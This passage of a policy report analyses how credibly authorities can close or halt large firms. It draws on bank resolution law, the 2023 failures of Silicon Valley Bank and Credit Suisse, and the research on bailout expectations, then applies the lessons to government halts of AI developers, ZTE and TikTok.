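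The FDIC must remove the managers and impose losses on investors in a set order. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires the FDIC to determine that it is acting for the sake of financial stability and not to preserve the company. Shareholders get nothing until the FDIC has paid every other claim in full. FindLaw's *12 U.S.C. § 5386* also bars the FDIC from becoming a shareholder, so the government cannot end up owning the bank by closing it.

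Financial contracts are a more urgent problem, because derivatives and similar contracts usually let one party cancel when the other fails. If thousands of counterparties canceled at once and sold the collateral they held, prices would fall and other companies would get into trouble. Title II therefore imposes a stay of one business day, during which counterparties cannot end these contracts because of the receivership. If the FDIC moves the contracts to the bridge company within that day, the counterparties lose the right to cancel them because of the failure.

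Most of a large group's derivatives belong to the subsidiaries, which have not failed, but the parent often guarantees those contracts. The stay covers them too, as long as the bridge company takes over the guarantee in time or the FDIC provides other adequate protection.

There was some doubt about whether a court in London, for instance, would respect an American stay on a contract under English law. So in 2017 US regulators made the largest banks write similar terms into their contracts. Most complied by signing a standard agreement drawn up by the derivatives industry's trade association. These terms also apply in an ordinary bankruptcy, which the Title II stay does not cover.

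### The Orderly Liquidation Fund

A company can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash. Even after the bondholders have absorbed the losses, lenders might wait before renewing their loans to the bridge company. The Orderly Liquidation Fund, held at the Treasury, is meant to cover this gap. The FDIC can borrow from it to lend to the bridge company, or use it to guarantee the bridge company's borrowing from private lenders.

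The FDIC can at first borrow up to 10% of the total assets in the failed company's latest accounts, so it could borrow up to $200 billion for a group with $2 trillion of assets. To borrow more, or for longer than 30 days, the FDIC must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury. The limit then becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The loans carry an interest surcharge to encourage the bridge company to return to private lenders quickly.

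If the company's assets are worth less than the loans, the FDIC must recover the difference within about five years by charging other large financial companies. The FDIC considers this unlikely because the Fund gets its money back before the bondholders do.

Officials would probably be afraid to use Title II without the Fund, because a bank that reopened under government control on Monday and ran out of cash on Tuesday would be about the worst possible outcome. The Fund is unavailable in bankruptcy, and the FDIC expects the choice between bankruptcy and Title II to depend largely on whether the company has enough cash of its own.

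### Is the Fund a bailout by another name?

Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor and one of the strategy's best-known critics, predicted in the title of a 2015 article that the industry's plan "Will Ensure Future Bailouts for Wall Street".

Single point of entry is meant to spare everyone who lends to the operating subsidiaries, including professional investors who lend large sums overnight. These lenders can see in advance that they will be spared, so they have little reason to care how risky the bank is. When it fails, the Treasury lends the money the subsidiaries need to keep paying them. The bondholders do lose money, but many bonds belong to pension funds and mutual funds, so some of the loss would fall on ordinary savers.

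Supporters reply that the law forbids what made the 2008 bailouts so unpopular. Shareholders lose their investment and the responsible managers lose their jobs. The Treasury's money is a loan, and if the failed company cannot repay it, the financial industry must, because the law bars any loss to taxpayers.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bailout. Zhang cites Anthony Casey and Eric Posner, who define a bailout as a government payment, including a loan, that lets a company short of cash pay its creditors "when the agent is not entitled to those payments under a statutory scheme". A loan from the Fund would follow a statutory scheme, so it is arguably not a bailout under this definition, though the distinction will matter little to an overnight lender who is repaid in full.

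The reply holds for shareholders, managers and probably taxpayers, but not for short-term lenders, whom the strategy deliberately protects because they are the ones who would run. These lenders still have an incentive to lend carelessly, which the long-term debt requirement only partly offsets by giving bondholders a reason to watch the bank. Charging the rest of the industry for any shortfall would also make careful banks pay for a reckless one, perhaps during a crisis that had weakened them too.

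Officials might still break the rules under pressure, and Cochrane predicted that they would rescue creditors again. Regulators have not yet used Title II on any company. When the FDIC published its overview, its chairman at the time, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that until the agency had resolved one of the largest US banks "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

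### What goes into a living will

Congress originally required resolution plans from bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, although some smaller groups with a lot of foreign or non-bank business still file. Any other financial company that a council of regulators has placed under Federal Reserve supervision must also file. The eight largest US groups file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a narrower one on topics the regulators choose. Other large banks file every three years, and many foreign banks file a reduced version.

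A plan must show how the company could go through bankruptcy quickly without serious damage to the financial system. It has to describe the group's assets, debts and main counterparties, who owns what within the group, which parts guarantee one another, and who has a claim on its collateral. It must also explain how the group shields its insured banks from the risks of its other businesses. The statute separately requires reports on how much the company and other large financial firms have at stake in each other.

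To write a plausible plan, banks had to cut the number of legal entities and identify businesses they could sell. They rewrote supplier contracts to stay in force if the bank failed, and worked out how to retain essential staff and keep access to payment systems. They also built systems to estimate how much cash and capital each subsidiary would need, and set internal triggers for the board to consider bankruptcy while there is still enough money to pay for it. Regulators have recommended that subsidiaries providing critical services hold enough to run for six months without help from the parent.

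The plans assume bankruptcy, but the same preparations would help the FDIC in a Title II receivership. By 2019, all eight of the largest US groups had adopted single point of entry in their plans. Zhang thinks it is odd to plan for bankruptcy at all. Banks have a special procedure today because, before the FDIC existed, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors recovered only part of their money.

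Preparing a resolution plan took between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year, and cost from $500,000 to $105 million, according to an early Government Accountability Office study that Zhang cites. The Federal Reserve had 144 staff assessing plans in 2015. Between 2012 and 2023 the FDIC collected 914 plans from 163 institutions.

### The sanctions, and the 2016 rejections

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan and can jointly find that it is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly resolution. The bank must then submit a better one. If it doesn't, they can require it to hold more capital or cash, or can restrict its growth and activities. If it still has no credible plan after two years, they can order it to sell businesses or assets.

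The Federal Reserve and the FDIC made full use of the first step in April 2016, when they jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo and gave them until October to correct specific deficiencies. Two other banks avoided joint rejection only because the agencies disagreed. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's plan not credible.

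Four of the five banks fixed their plans. Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies, but in December the agencies found that it had not adequately fixed the other two, which concerned how it organised its legal entities and the services those entities shared. They barred it from setting up new international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank businesses if it did not produce an adequate plan by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo revised the plan again, and the agencies lifted the restrictions that April.

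This is decent evidence that regulators will penalise a very large bank for being hard to close. But this penalty was easy to impose because it risked little harm to others. Nobody's mortgage or salary payment depended on whether Wells Fargo could open another foreign subsidiary. Ordering a bank to sell an existing business would have been much harder, and the agencies have never done it.

The episode also shows how much the judgment depended on the regulators' standards, since a bank could pass with one agency and fail with the other. A plan is credible in the legal sense if the two agencies have not jointly rejected it, which does not establish that it would work.

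### The rules in 2026

The main Title I requirements are still in force, but political opinion has turned against them. In May 2026 the two agencies reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026) adds that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had corrected the weaknesses in how their 2023 plans handled derivatives.

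The clean result could mean that the banks have improved, the reviewers have become more lenient, or both. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that he called the process "seriously flawed" and "extralegal" because, in his view, regulators had used informal guidance to impose binding requirements without consultation. He also wants longer gaps between plans.

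The FDIC also has a separate rule that requires resolution plans from insured banks themselves, not their parent companies. In June 2026 it proposed raising the threshold for this rule from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets (Roland, *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*, 2026). The proposal would also remove more than half of the required contents and focus more on operational information the FDIC would need in a failure, and less on strategy (Cleary Gottlieb, *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, 2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal would leave the Title I regime unchanged, though the FDIC had already said it would look for overlap between the two sets of plans (regreport.info, *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent*, 2025).

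Some of this may be an improvement, since someone taking over a bank on a Friday night needs the names of the people who run the payment system more than an essay on strategy. But a requirement that costs up to $105 million a year and has no visible use in good times will always have opponents, and the planning can help in a crisis only if it survives the many good years beforehand.

### What each feature is for

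Each part of the system addresses a reason an official might hesitate to close a large bank, but most leave another reason unaddressed.

| Feature | Cause of hesitation it removes or reduces | What can still hold officials back |
|---|---|---|
| Two board votes and the Secretary's decision | One official would take all the blame | Any of the three can block the receivership |
| 24-hour court review | A lawsuit could drag on while lenders flee | A mistake would be hard to reverse |
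| Single point of entry and bridge company | Customers would lose essential services | Nobody has tried it on a large banking group |
| Long-term debt at the parent | Losses would fall on depositors and short-term lenders | Losses could exceed the debt, or bondholders could demand a rescue |
| Removal of responsible managers | Intervening would seem to reward failure | New leaders must take over in a weekend |
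| Stay on financial contracts | Counterparties would all cancel at once | The FDIC has one business day to move the contracts |
| Orderly Liquidation Fund | The company could run out of cash after the takeover | Critics will call it a bailout |
| Charge on other financial companies | Taxpayers could lose money | The charge could weaken other banks in a crisis |
| Living wills | Officials would not know how the company fits together | The plan may not suit the actual failure |
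| Sanctions for inadequate plans | The company could let itself become too complex to close | Both agencies must agree, and the heaviest sanction is itself disruptive |

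## What authorities did when large banks failed

Nobody has used Title II, so the best evidence on whether officials carry out such plans comes from bank failures handled under other laws. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California and Credit Suisse in Zurich collapsed within ten days of each other. Both had resolution plans, and in both cases officials protected people who were supposed to bear losses under the rules.

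### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. US deposit insurance covers only the first $250,000 of a customer's money at each bank, and more than 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Over 40% of its assets were government bonds and similar securities that it had planned to hold until they matured, and these had lost value as interest rates rose.

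On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Its share price fell 60% the next day. Many of its customers knew one another and discussed the bank on social media. By Thursday evening they had withdrawn more than $40 billion, and they were due to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

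The FDIC at first treated SVB like any other failed bank. It moved the insured deposits to a new bank and announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week. They would get a certificate for the rest, and its value would depend on how much the FDIC recovered from SVB's assets.

This policy lasted two days. Depositors started to run on other banks, and on Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC then voted to recommend a "systemic risk exception", which frees the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest way of handling a failed bank. The Treasury Secretary agreed, and the FDIC guaranteed every deposit at both banks. The Federal Reserve also opened a new lending facility for the whole banking system. It lent for up to a year against safe bonds at face value, even if their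 market price was lower.

The FDIC put the cost of protecting SVB's uninsured depositors at $14.2 billion, which other banks must repay through a special charge. By a rough calculation, that is a tenth of the uninsured money still in SVB when it closed. The rescue is one of the clearest examples of time inconsistency, because large depositors were supposed to bear some of the risk of choosing a bad bank, but officials abandoned that policy between Friday and Sunday.

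### What officials abandoned

The resolution plan SVB filed in 2022 proposed that the FDIC sell the bank whole or in parts. When SVB failed, the FDIC put it into a bridge bank, dismissed its board and most of its senior executives, and within about two weeks sold all its deposits and loans to First Citizens, a smaller bank from North Carolina. SVB's shareholders lost their investment, and its unsecured creditors other than depositors took losses too. Zhang therefore overstates what happened in writing that regulators "threw out the resolution playbook".

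Title II could not have replaced this process either, because it excludes insured banks. Zhang explains this exclusion but suggests in the same article that the FDIC could have used Title II to keep SVB's main operations running. The FDIC could at most have used it on SVB's parent company, but the run was on the bank. The parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy a week later, much as Title I plans assume.

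Officials kept most of the standard procedure but spared uninsured depositors from losses. SVB's resolution plan probably made little difference. It was the bank's first, filed only in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed. SVB also was not required to issue the long-term debt that the largest banking groups must hold. The Financial Stability Board thinks such debt would have helped, because its holders would have taken losses before any depositor.

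### Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities departed much further from their plan. Zhang reports that a year before Credit Suisse collapsed, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had approved the bank's emergency plans and called them "effective and ready to implement". FINMA was more cautious about resolving the whole international group, noting "continued progress" but saying that some work on valuation and restructuring remained.

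In the first half of October 2022, after years of scandals at Credit Suisse and a burst of rumours about its solvency, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived this run. Over the following months, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, prepared a single-point-of-entry resolution with regulators in the US and the UK. It had the bank valued twice, drafted the legal order, and reviewed English translations of it with foreign officials.

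SVB's failure unsettled investors worldwide. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual accounts, and a large shareholder said publicly that it would not invest more. On March 15 a second run began. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for 50 billion francs, and that evening the central bank and FINMA declared that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday, March 19, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

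Officials had considered nationalising Credit Suisse but rejected the idea early. That left resolution or a sale to UBS, the other giant Swiss bank. Foreign regulators received near-final resolution documents on Saturday morning, and on Sunday UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse.

| | The merger | The prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs | Would have lost everything |
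| Additional Tier 1 bonds, which absorb losses before other bonds | Holders lost about 16 billion francs in face value | Holders would have lost everything |
| Bonds that FINMA could convert into shares | Holders lost nothing | Holders would have become the bank's owners |
| Central bank lending | Two facilities of up to 100 billion francs each | A facility of 100 billion francs |
| Government guarantee against losses | Up to 9 billion francs, after UBS bore the first 5 billion | None |

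The Swiss government issued an emergency decree so that UBS and Credit Suisse could merge without a vote by either bank's shareholders. According to Zhang, officials also waived competition law, threatened to remove Credit Suisse directors who objected, and agreed to protect UBS from the consequences of Credit Suisse's past misconduct.

Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. In this case, shareholders kept something while holders of the Additional Tier 1 bonds lost everything. This alarmed investors in similar bonds elsewhere, and authorities in Britain, the EU and Hong Kong issued statements to reassure them.

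Taxpayers did not lose money. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. But Switzerland now has a single giant bank whose balance sheet is about twice the size of its economy. Zhang sees no chance of making Swiss resolution credible again, because there is no other large bank left to use it on.

### The reasons Swiss officials gave

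The American bank failures had already shaken markets, and Swiss officials feared that imposing losses on bondholders would spread the panic to other banks. They also doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised, independent Credit Suisse, and they expected legal and practical difficulties. A merger would provide certainty by Monday morning. FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort, to be used only if nothing else would stabilise the bank equally well.

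The worry about customers seems to me the strongest of these reasons.

The resolution would have converted bonds into shares and reopened Credit Suisse with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require. But customers had left because they no longer trusted the bank, even though it had met its capital requirements all along. The extra capital would have made the bank safer but might not have brought them back.

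The fear of contagion is harder to assess. Most of the 13 large global investors whose representatives the Financial Stability Board interviewed in July 2023 had expected a resolution in which bondholders took losses, and they thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. A Swiss expert group on banking stability found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed thought a global crisis considerably less likely than the central bank and finance ministry did. The group added that nobody can reliably predict such things. Both sets of interviewees were also speaking after the danger had passed, and none of them would have been blamed for a crash.

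US securities law was a real but perhaps manageable obstacle to turning the convertible bonds into shares. US investors held a significant part of the bonds, and the law treats such a conversion as a sale of securities, so the bank would have had to register it or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have relied on its lawyers' opinion. FINMA believed it had found a lawful method.

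Swiss law also provided no public source of cash for a bank in resolution. The government had drafted a law to provide one and enacted the measure by emergency decree that weekend. *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, published before the 2023 failures, listed funding, government backstops and politics among the gaps in bank resolution. The lack of public cash cannot explain why the authorities chose a merger, though, because the merger needed emergency lending too.

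The narrowness of FINMA's plan may have mattered more. FINMA had prepared only to convert the bonds and keep Credit Suisse independent. It had not planned to sell the bank to a competitor as part of a resolution, because the bank seemed too large and complex. Officials who wanted to sell it to UBS and impose losses on the bondholders therefore had no prepared way to do both.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative, which FINMA would have used if the merger talks had failed. That conclusion deserves some caution, since the Board consulted the authorities involved while preparing the review, and its own members approved it. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, called the authorities' performance "mixed", according to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons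 for crisis management*. The alternative may still have helped without being used, because Credit Suisse's directors had reason to accept a poor offer from UBS if their shareholders would otherwise get nothing.

### Zhang's two explanations

Zhang argues first that resolution deals with one firm at a time and so cannot calm a panic about the whole system. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and officials let each one reopen only after reviewing it. Governments have rarely paused a whole industry in this way. Congress created deposit insurance the same year. In 2008, too, the measures that worked best supported entire markets.

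There were good reasons to fear a wider panic in 2023. The finance professor Amit Seru told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that SVB's losses from higher interest rates were not unusual. The average US bank's assets were worth about 9% less than its accounts showed. SVB relied unusually heavily on uninsured deposits, but First Republic, where 68% of deposits were uninsured, failed seven weeks after SVB.

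However, officials could deal with SVB and the wider system separately. They put SVB into receivership and lent to other banks. Zhang's argument explains why the lending was necessary, but not why SVB's depositors also needed a full guarantee. The lending alone might have stopped the runs, but nobody can tell because officials announced both measures on the same Sunday.

The argument also does not explain Credit Suisse, whose troubles Zhang regards as isolated. Zhang's examples of isolated failures do not show that resolution would have worked. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest US bank, suffered a run in 1984, the FDIC promised to protect all the bank's depositors and creditors. The rescue succeeded, but it spared creditors the losses that resolution is meant to impose on them.

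Germany's closure of Herstatt Bank in 1974 shows the harm a badly executed halt can do. Herstatt was only the country's thirty-fifth largest bank, but regulators closed it in the middle of the working day, when it had received payment on its currency trades but had not yet paid what it owed in return. Banks in New York held back payments, and the disruption spread abroad. Regulators might have avoided much of this by waiting until the trades had settled.

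Zhang's second explanation is that officials will not try an untested tool when a mistake would be disastrous. At first they cannot tell whether one bank is in trouble or all of them, so they fall back on what worked before. This fits Credit Suisse well but SVB less well, because the FDIC had closed thousands of banks and knew how to make uninsured depositors share the losses. It had announced on Friday that it would do so, then changed course because of the likely effect on depositors at other banks.

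Practising on smaller firms, as Zhang proposes, should make officials less afraid of an unfamiliar procedure, but it would do little if the procedure really would hurt a lot of people.

Political pressure pushed in the same direction. On the day SVB closed, David Sacks, then a private investor, demanded on social media that officials "Stop this crisis NOW" and place SVB with one of the four largest banks. Sacks later ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, which is much easier to do when nobody needs one. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since he wanted help for SVB's depositors and not its owners.

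### Banks whose investors did lose

European officials had already used an untested tool successfully. In June 2017 Banco Popular, one of Spain's largest banks, was running out of cash. The European Central Bank declared that the bank was failing, and overnight the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, used its powers for the first time. It wiped out the shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of junior bonds, then sold the bank to Santander for €1. Branches opened as usual the next morning, and depositors lost nothing.

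It helped that Santander was strong enough to absorb the losses, that markets were calm, and that the authorities did not need to impose losses on ordinary bondholders. But the case still shows that inexperience alone need not stop officials from acting.

The Bank of England had planned to put SVB's British subsidiary into an insolvency procedure, and on Friday, March 10, it announced that it would do so unless new information emerged. The announcement brought in potential buyers. By Monday the Bank had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The subsidiary's American parent lost its shares and junior debt. The threat of insolvency was believable because the subsidiary was small, with assets of £11.6 billion, and provided no services critical to the British financial system.

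First Republic was larger than SVB, with about $230 billion in assets. In May 2023 the FDIC closed it and immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, without using the systemic risk exception. The FDIC expected to lose $13 billion. Every depositor became a customer of JPMorgan Chase, so again none of them lost money.

In each of these cases, officials were willing to take a bank away from its owners but not to let its customers suffer, whether or not the law allowed it. Their threats against shareholders and junior investors were therefore fairly credible, although Credit Suisse's shareholders got something back, while threats that would have hurt depositors were not. An AI regulator could expect to find it much easier to carry out a pause that cost the developer's shareholders money than one that cut off service to hospitals.

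Every one of these banks also found a buyer, so none of these cases shows that officials would dare to act without one.

### What lenders expected

Researchers can estimate from market prices how strongly lenders believed officials would let a large bank fail, because lenders who expect a rescue will accept a lower interest rate from a risky bank.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied six of the largest US banks from 2001 to 2022. They built a model of how investors value a bank and fitted it to the banks' accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. This let them separate the chance that a bank would become insolvent from the chance that the government would then rescue it. Before the 2008 crisis, prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would refuse to rescue an insolvent bank. Afterwards this rose to about 10%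 and eventually to as much as 20%, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025).

The model still put the chance of a rescue at about 87% on average. Yet Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' borrowing costs were roughly 170% higher than before the crisis, after allowing for changes in the risk of insolvency. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. If p is the chance of no rescue and L is the share of their money that lenders would then lose, their expected loss when a bank becomes insolvent is

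p × L.

Suppose lenders to a bank would lose half their money if officials carried out a threat to impose losses on them. If the chance of that is 5%, lenders expect to lose 2.5 cents on the dollar. If it is 13%, they expect to lose 6.5 cents, which is 160% more. A threat that officials will probably not carry out can therefore still make lenders much more careful.

Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached a similar result by comparing the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default with the price of options that pay out when its shares collapse. The option price indicates how likely investors think a default is. After 2010, option prices implied that defaults were about as unlikely as before the crisis, but insurance stayed expensive. Lenders must therefore have expected to lose more if a default happened.

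Falasconi's full model also allows for stricter capital rules and for how banks change their borrowing in response. In this model, the chance of a rescue was about 94% before 2008, fell to about 75% after Congress passed Dodd-Frank, and later rose to about 85%. The extra interest that large banks paid on unsecured debt rose by 0.34 percentage points, and Falasconi attributes 0.28 points of that rise to lower expectations of a rescue.

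The probabilities depend heavily on the model. Duffie (2020), describing an earlier version of the same research in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, put the chance of a rescue at 65% before the crisis and 20% afterwards. In the published version, it fell from about 95% to 87%. Both versions show a decline, but only the published one implies that lenders still thought a rescue likely after the crisis.

The reforms probably made rescues seem less certain. The study does not show what investors concluded from the events of 2023 because, as Berndt told the Australian National University, it ends in 2022. Many investors had expected Credit Suisse's bondholders to take losses, so the merger may have led them to expect a rescue next time.

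### Failing banks and elections

Officials who intend to close a bank can still put it off. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one, even when Brown and Dinç accounted for the condition of the economy and the bank.

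The same thing happens in the United States. Liu and Ngo (2014) compared the timing of bank failures with elections for state governor, whose dates do not depend on the banks' health. They estimated that a bank which had survived so far was about 45% less likely to fail in the next period during the year before an election. The reduction was twice as large in states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature. Political influence is the more likely explanation, since it would be odd for banks to be healthiest just before elections, especially in those states. State officials have some say because a state regulator can close a bank that the state has chartered, as California's did with SVB.

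These studies measure delay, but a bank's finances eventually force authorities to act. An official reluctant to pause a solvent AI developer before an election faces no such deadline unless the law sets one.

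## What happened when technology companies were halted or tried to halt themselves

Officials sometimes halt financially healthy companies. The US government has halted an AI developer, a maker of telephone equipment and the deepwater oil drillers in the Gulf of Mexico, and Congress tried to halt TikTok. AI developers have also tried to stop themselves, or promised that they would.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

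On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked anything that looked like help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told government officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

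Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. At least five other companies also called officials, who spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. At about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. the public no longer had access to Fable.

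The government had ordered only a partial halt. Anthropic halted the model completely because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An authority can't get a partial halt if the developer can only turn the model off for everyone.

The legal basis for the directive is unclear. Nobody has published its text, and Perez points out that the government never said what law it relied on. An executive order on AI, signed shortly before, explicitly stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Fortune complained that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went.

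Anthropic complied at once but publicly disputed the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the bypass narrow and said that recalling a model on such evidence would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Security specialists also objected, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and more than 100 demanded a reversal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). The law firm Steptoe quotes an open letter led by the security expert Alex Stamos, saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

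The halt ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1 after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers had tested the classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

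The halt may have removed very little danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate to the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access itself.

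Both sides had reasons to settle, and the classifier gave them something to agree on. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that the risk of another sudden shutdown could have spoiled the sale. The government had the reputation of the American AI industry to consider.

The Fable order probably made the government's power more credible. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. It released the model only to partners the government had approved, then to the public on July 9. A person familiar with the Fable order had predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Regulators want this deterrent effect, but it works just as well for an official with bad reasons.

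### Did Anthropic's customers leave?

The disruption was probably smaller than Anthropic's description of Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" suggests. Fable had been on sale for three days, so far fewer people than that can have depended on it.

Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. There is little sign that American businesses left. The payments company Ramp tracks what its business customers spend on AI, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. OpenAI's share rose by only 0.23 points, to 39.7%. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that demand for cheaper and Chinese models had not visibly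 hurt either company.

These figures could miss a lot. A business that moved half its AI budget to a competitor would still count as an Anthropic customer. Also, Ramp's data cover American businesses, while the order was aimed at foreigners, who had the most reason to look for alternatives. Fortune suggested at the time that foreign customers might switch to models from their own countries, but no comparable data show whether they did.

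Customers had an easy substitute because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. According to Ramp figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the older Opus 4.8 still took 28% of businesses' spending on Anthropic models in July, when Fable was available again. Fable took 11.4% in its first month back. Some customers may have avoided Fable because the government had switched it off before, but it was also Anthropic's most expensive model, and the company insisted on keeping users' data for 30 days.

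The fears for Anthropic's share sale mostly did not come true. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by May 2027 from 88% to 78%, but Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press headlined its report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic did have to describe the June order in its prospectus and warn investors that similar ones could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with a separate dispute in February, when the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

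### ZTE and a threat too large to keep

In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The US Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to the company but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the agreement. The threat was very clear, because both sides knew the trigger and the punishment beforehand.

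ZTE then falsely told the department that it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the scheme, when it had paid them their full bonuses. In April 2018 the department activated the ban. ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had ceased. The ban also hurt American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which made optical components, had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE the year before, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

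ZTE's most effective advocate was the Chinese government, which was negotiating with the US over trade. On May 13 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business quickly, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for compliance officers chosen by the department. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a bill with a provision to restore the ban, but negotiators dropped that provision. The department lifted the ban on July 13, three months after imposing it.

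The case illustrates time inconsistency. A threat to destroy ZTE may have looked like the strongest possible deterrent when the department wrote it into the settlement. But once ZTE had broken the rules anyway, carrying out the threat for seven years would have destroyed a major employer and damaged relations with China, and the President preferred a fine.

The punishment that replaced the ban was still severe. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018, roughly $1 billion, and its leaders lost their jobs. In this report's terms, a failed halt turned into a mild restructuring, which the department might have found easier to threaten from the start. Chinese companies learned from the ban not to rely on American chips, which made the same threat weaker in future. A country that relied on American AI models could learn a similar lesson from losing Fable.

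### TikTok and a ban that presidents postponed

The halt Congress ordered for TikTok had an unusually strong legal foundation. In April 2024, large majorities passed a law that gave ByteDance, the video app's Chinese owner, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving TikTok or face fines of up to $5,000 per user, a possible total of $850 billion for its 170 million American users. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

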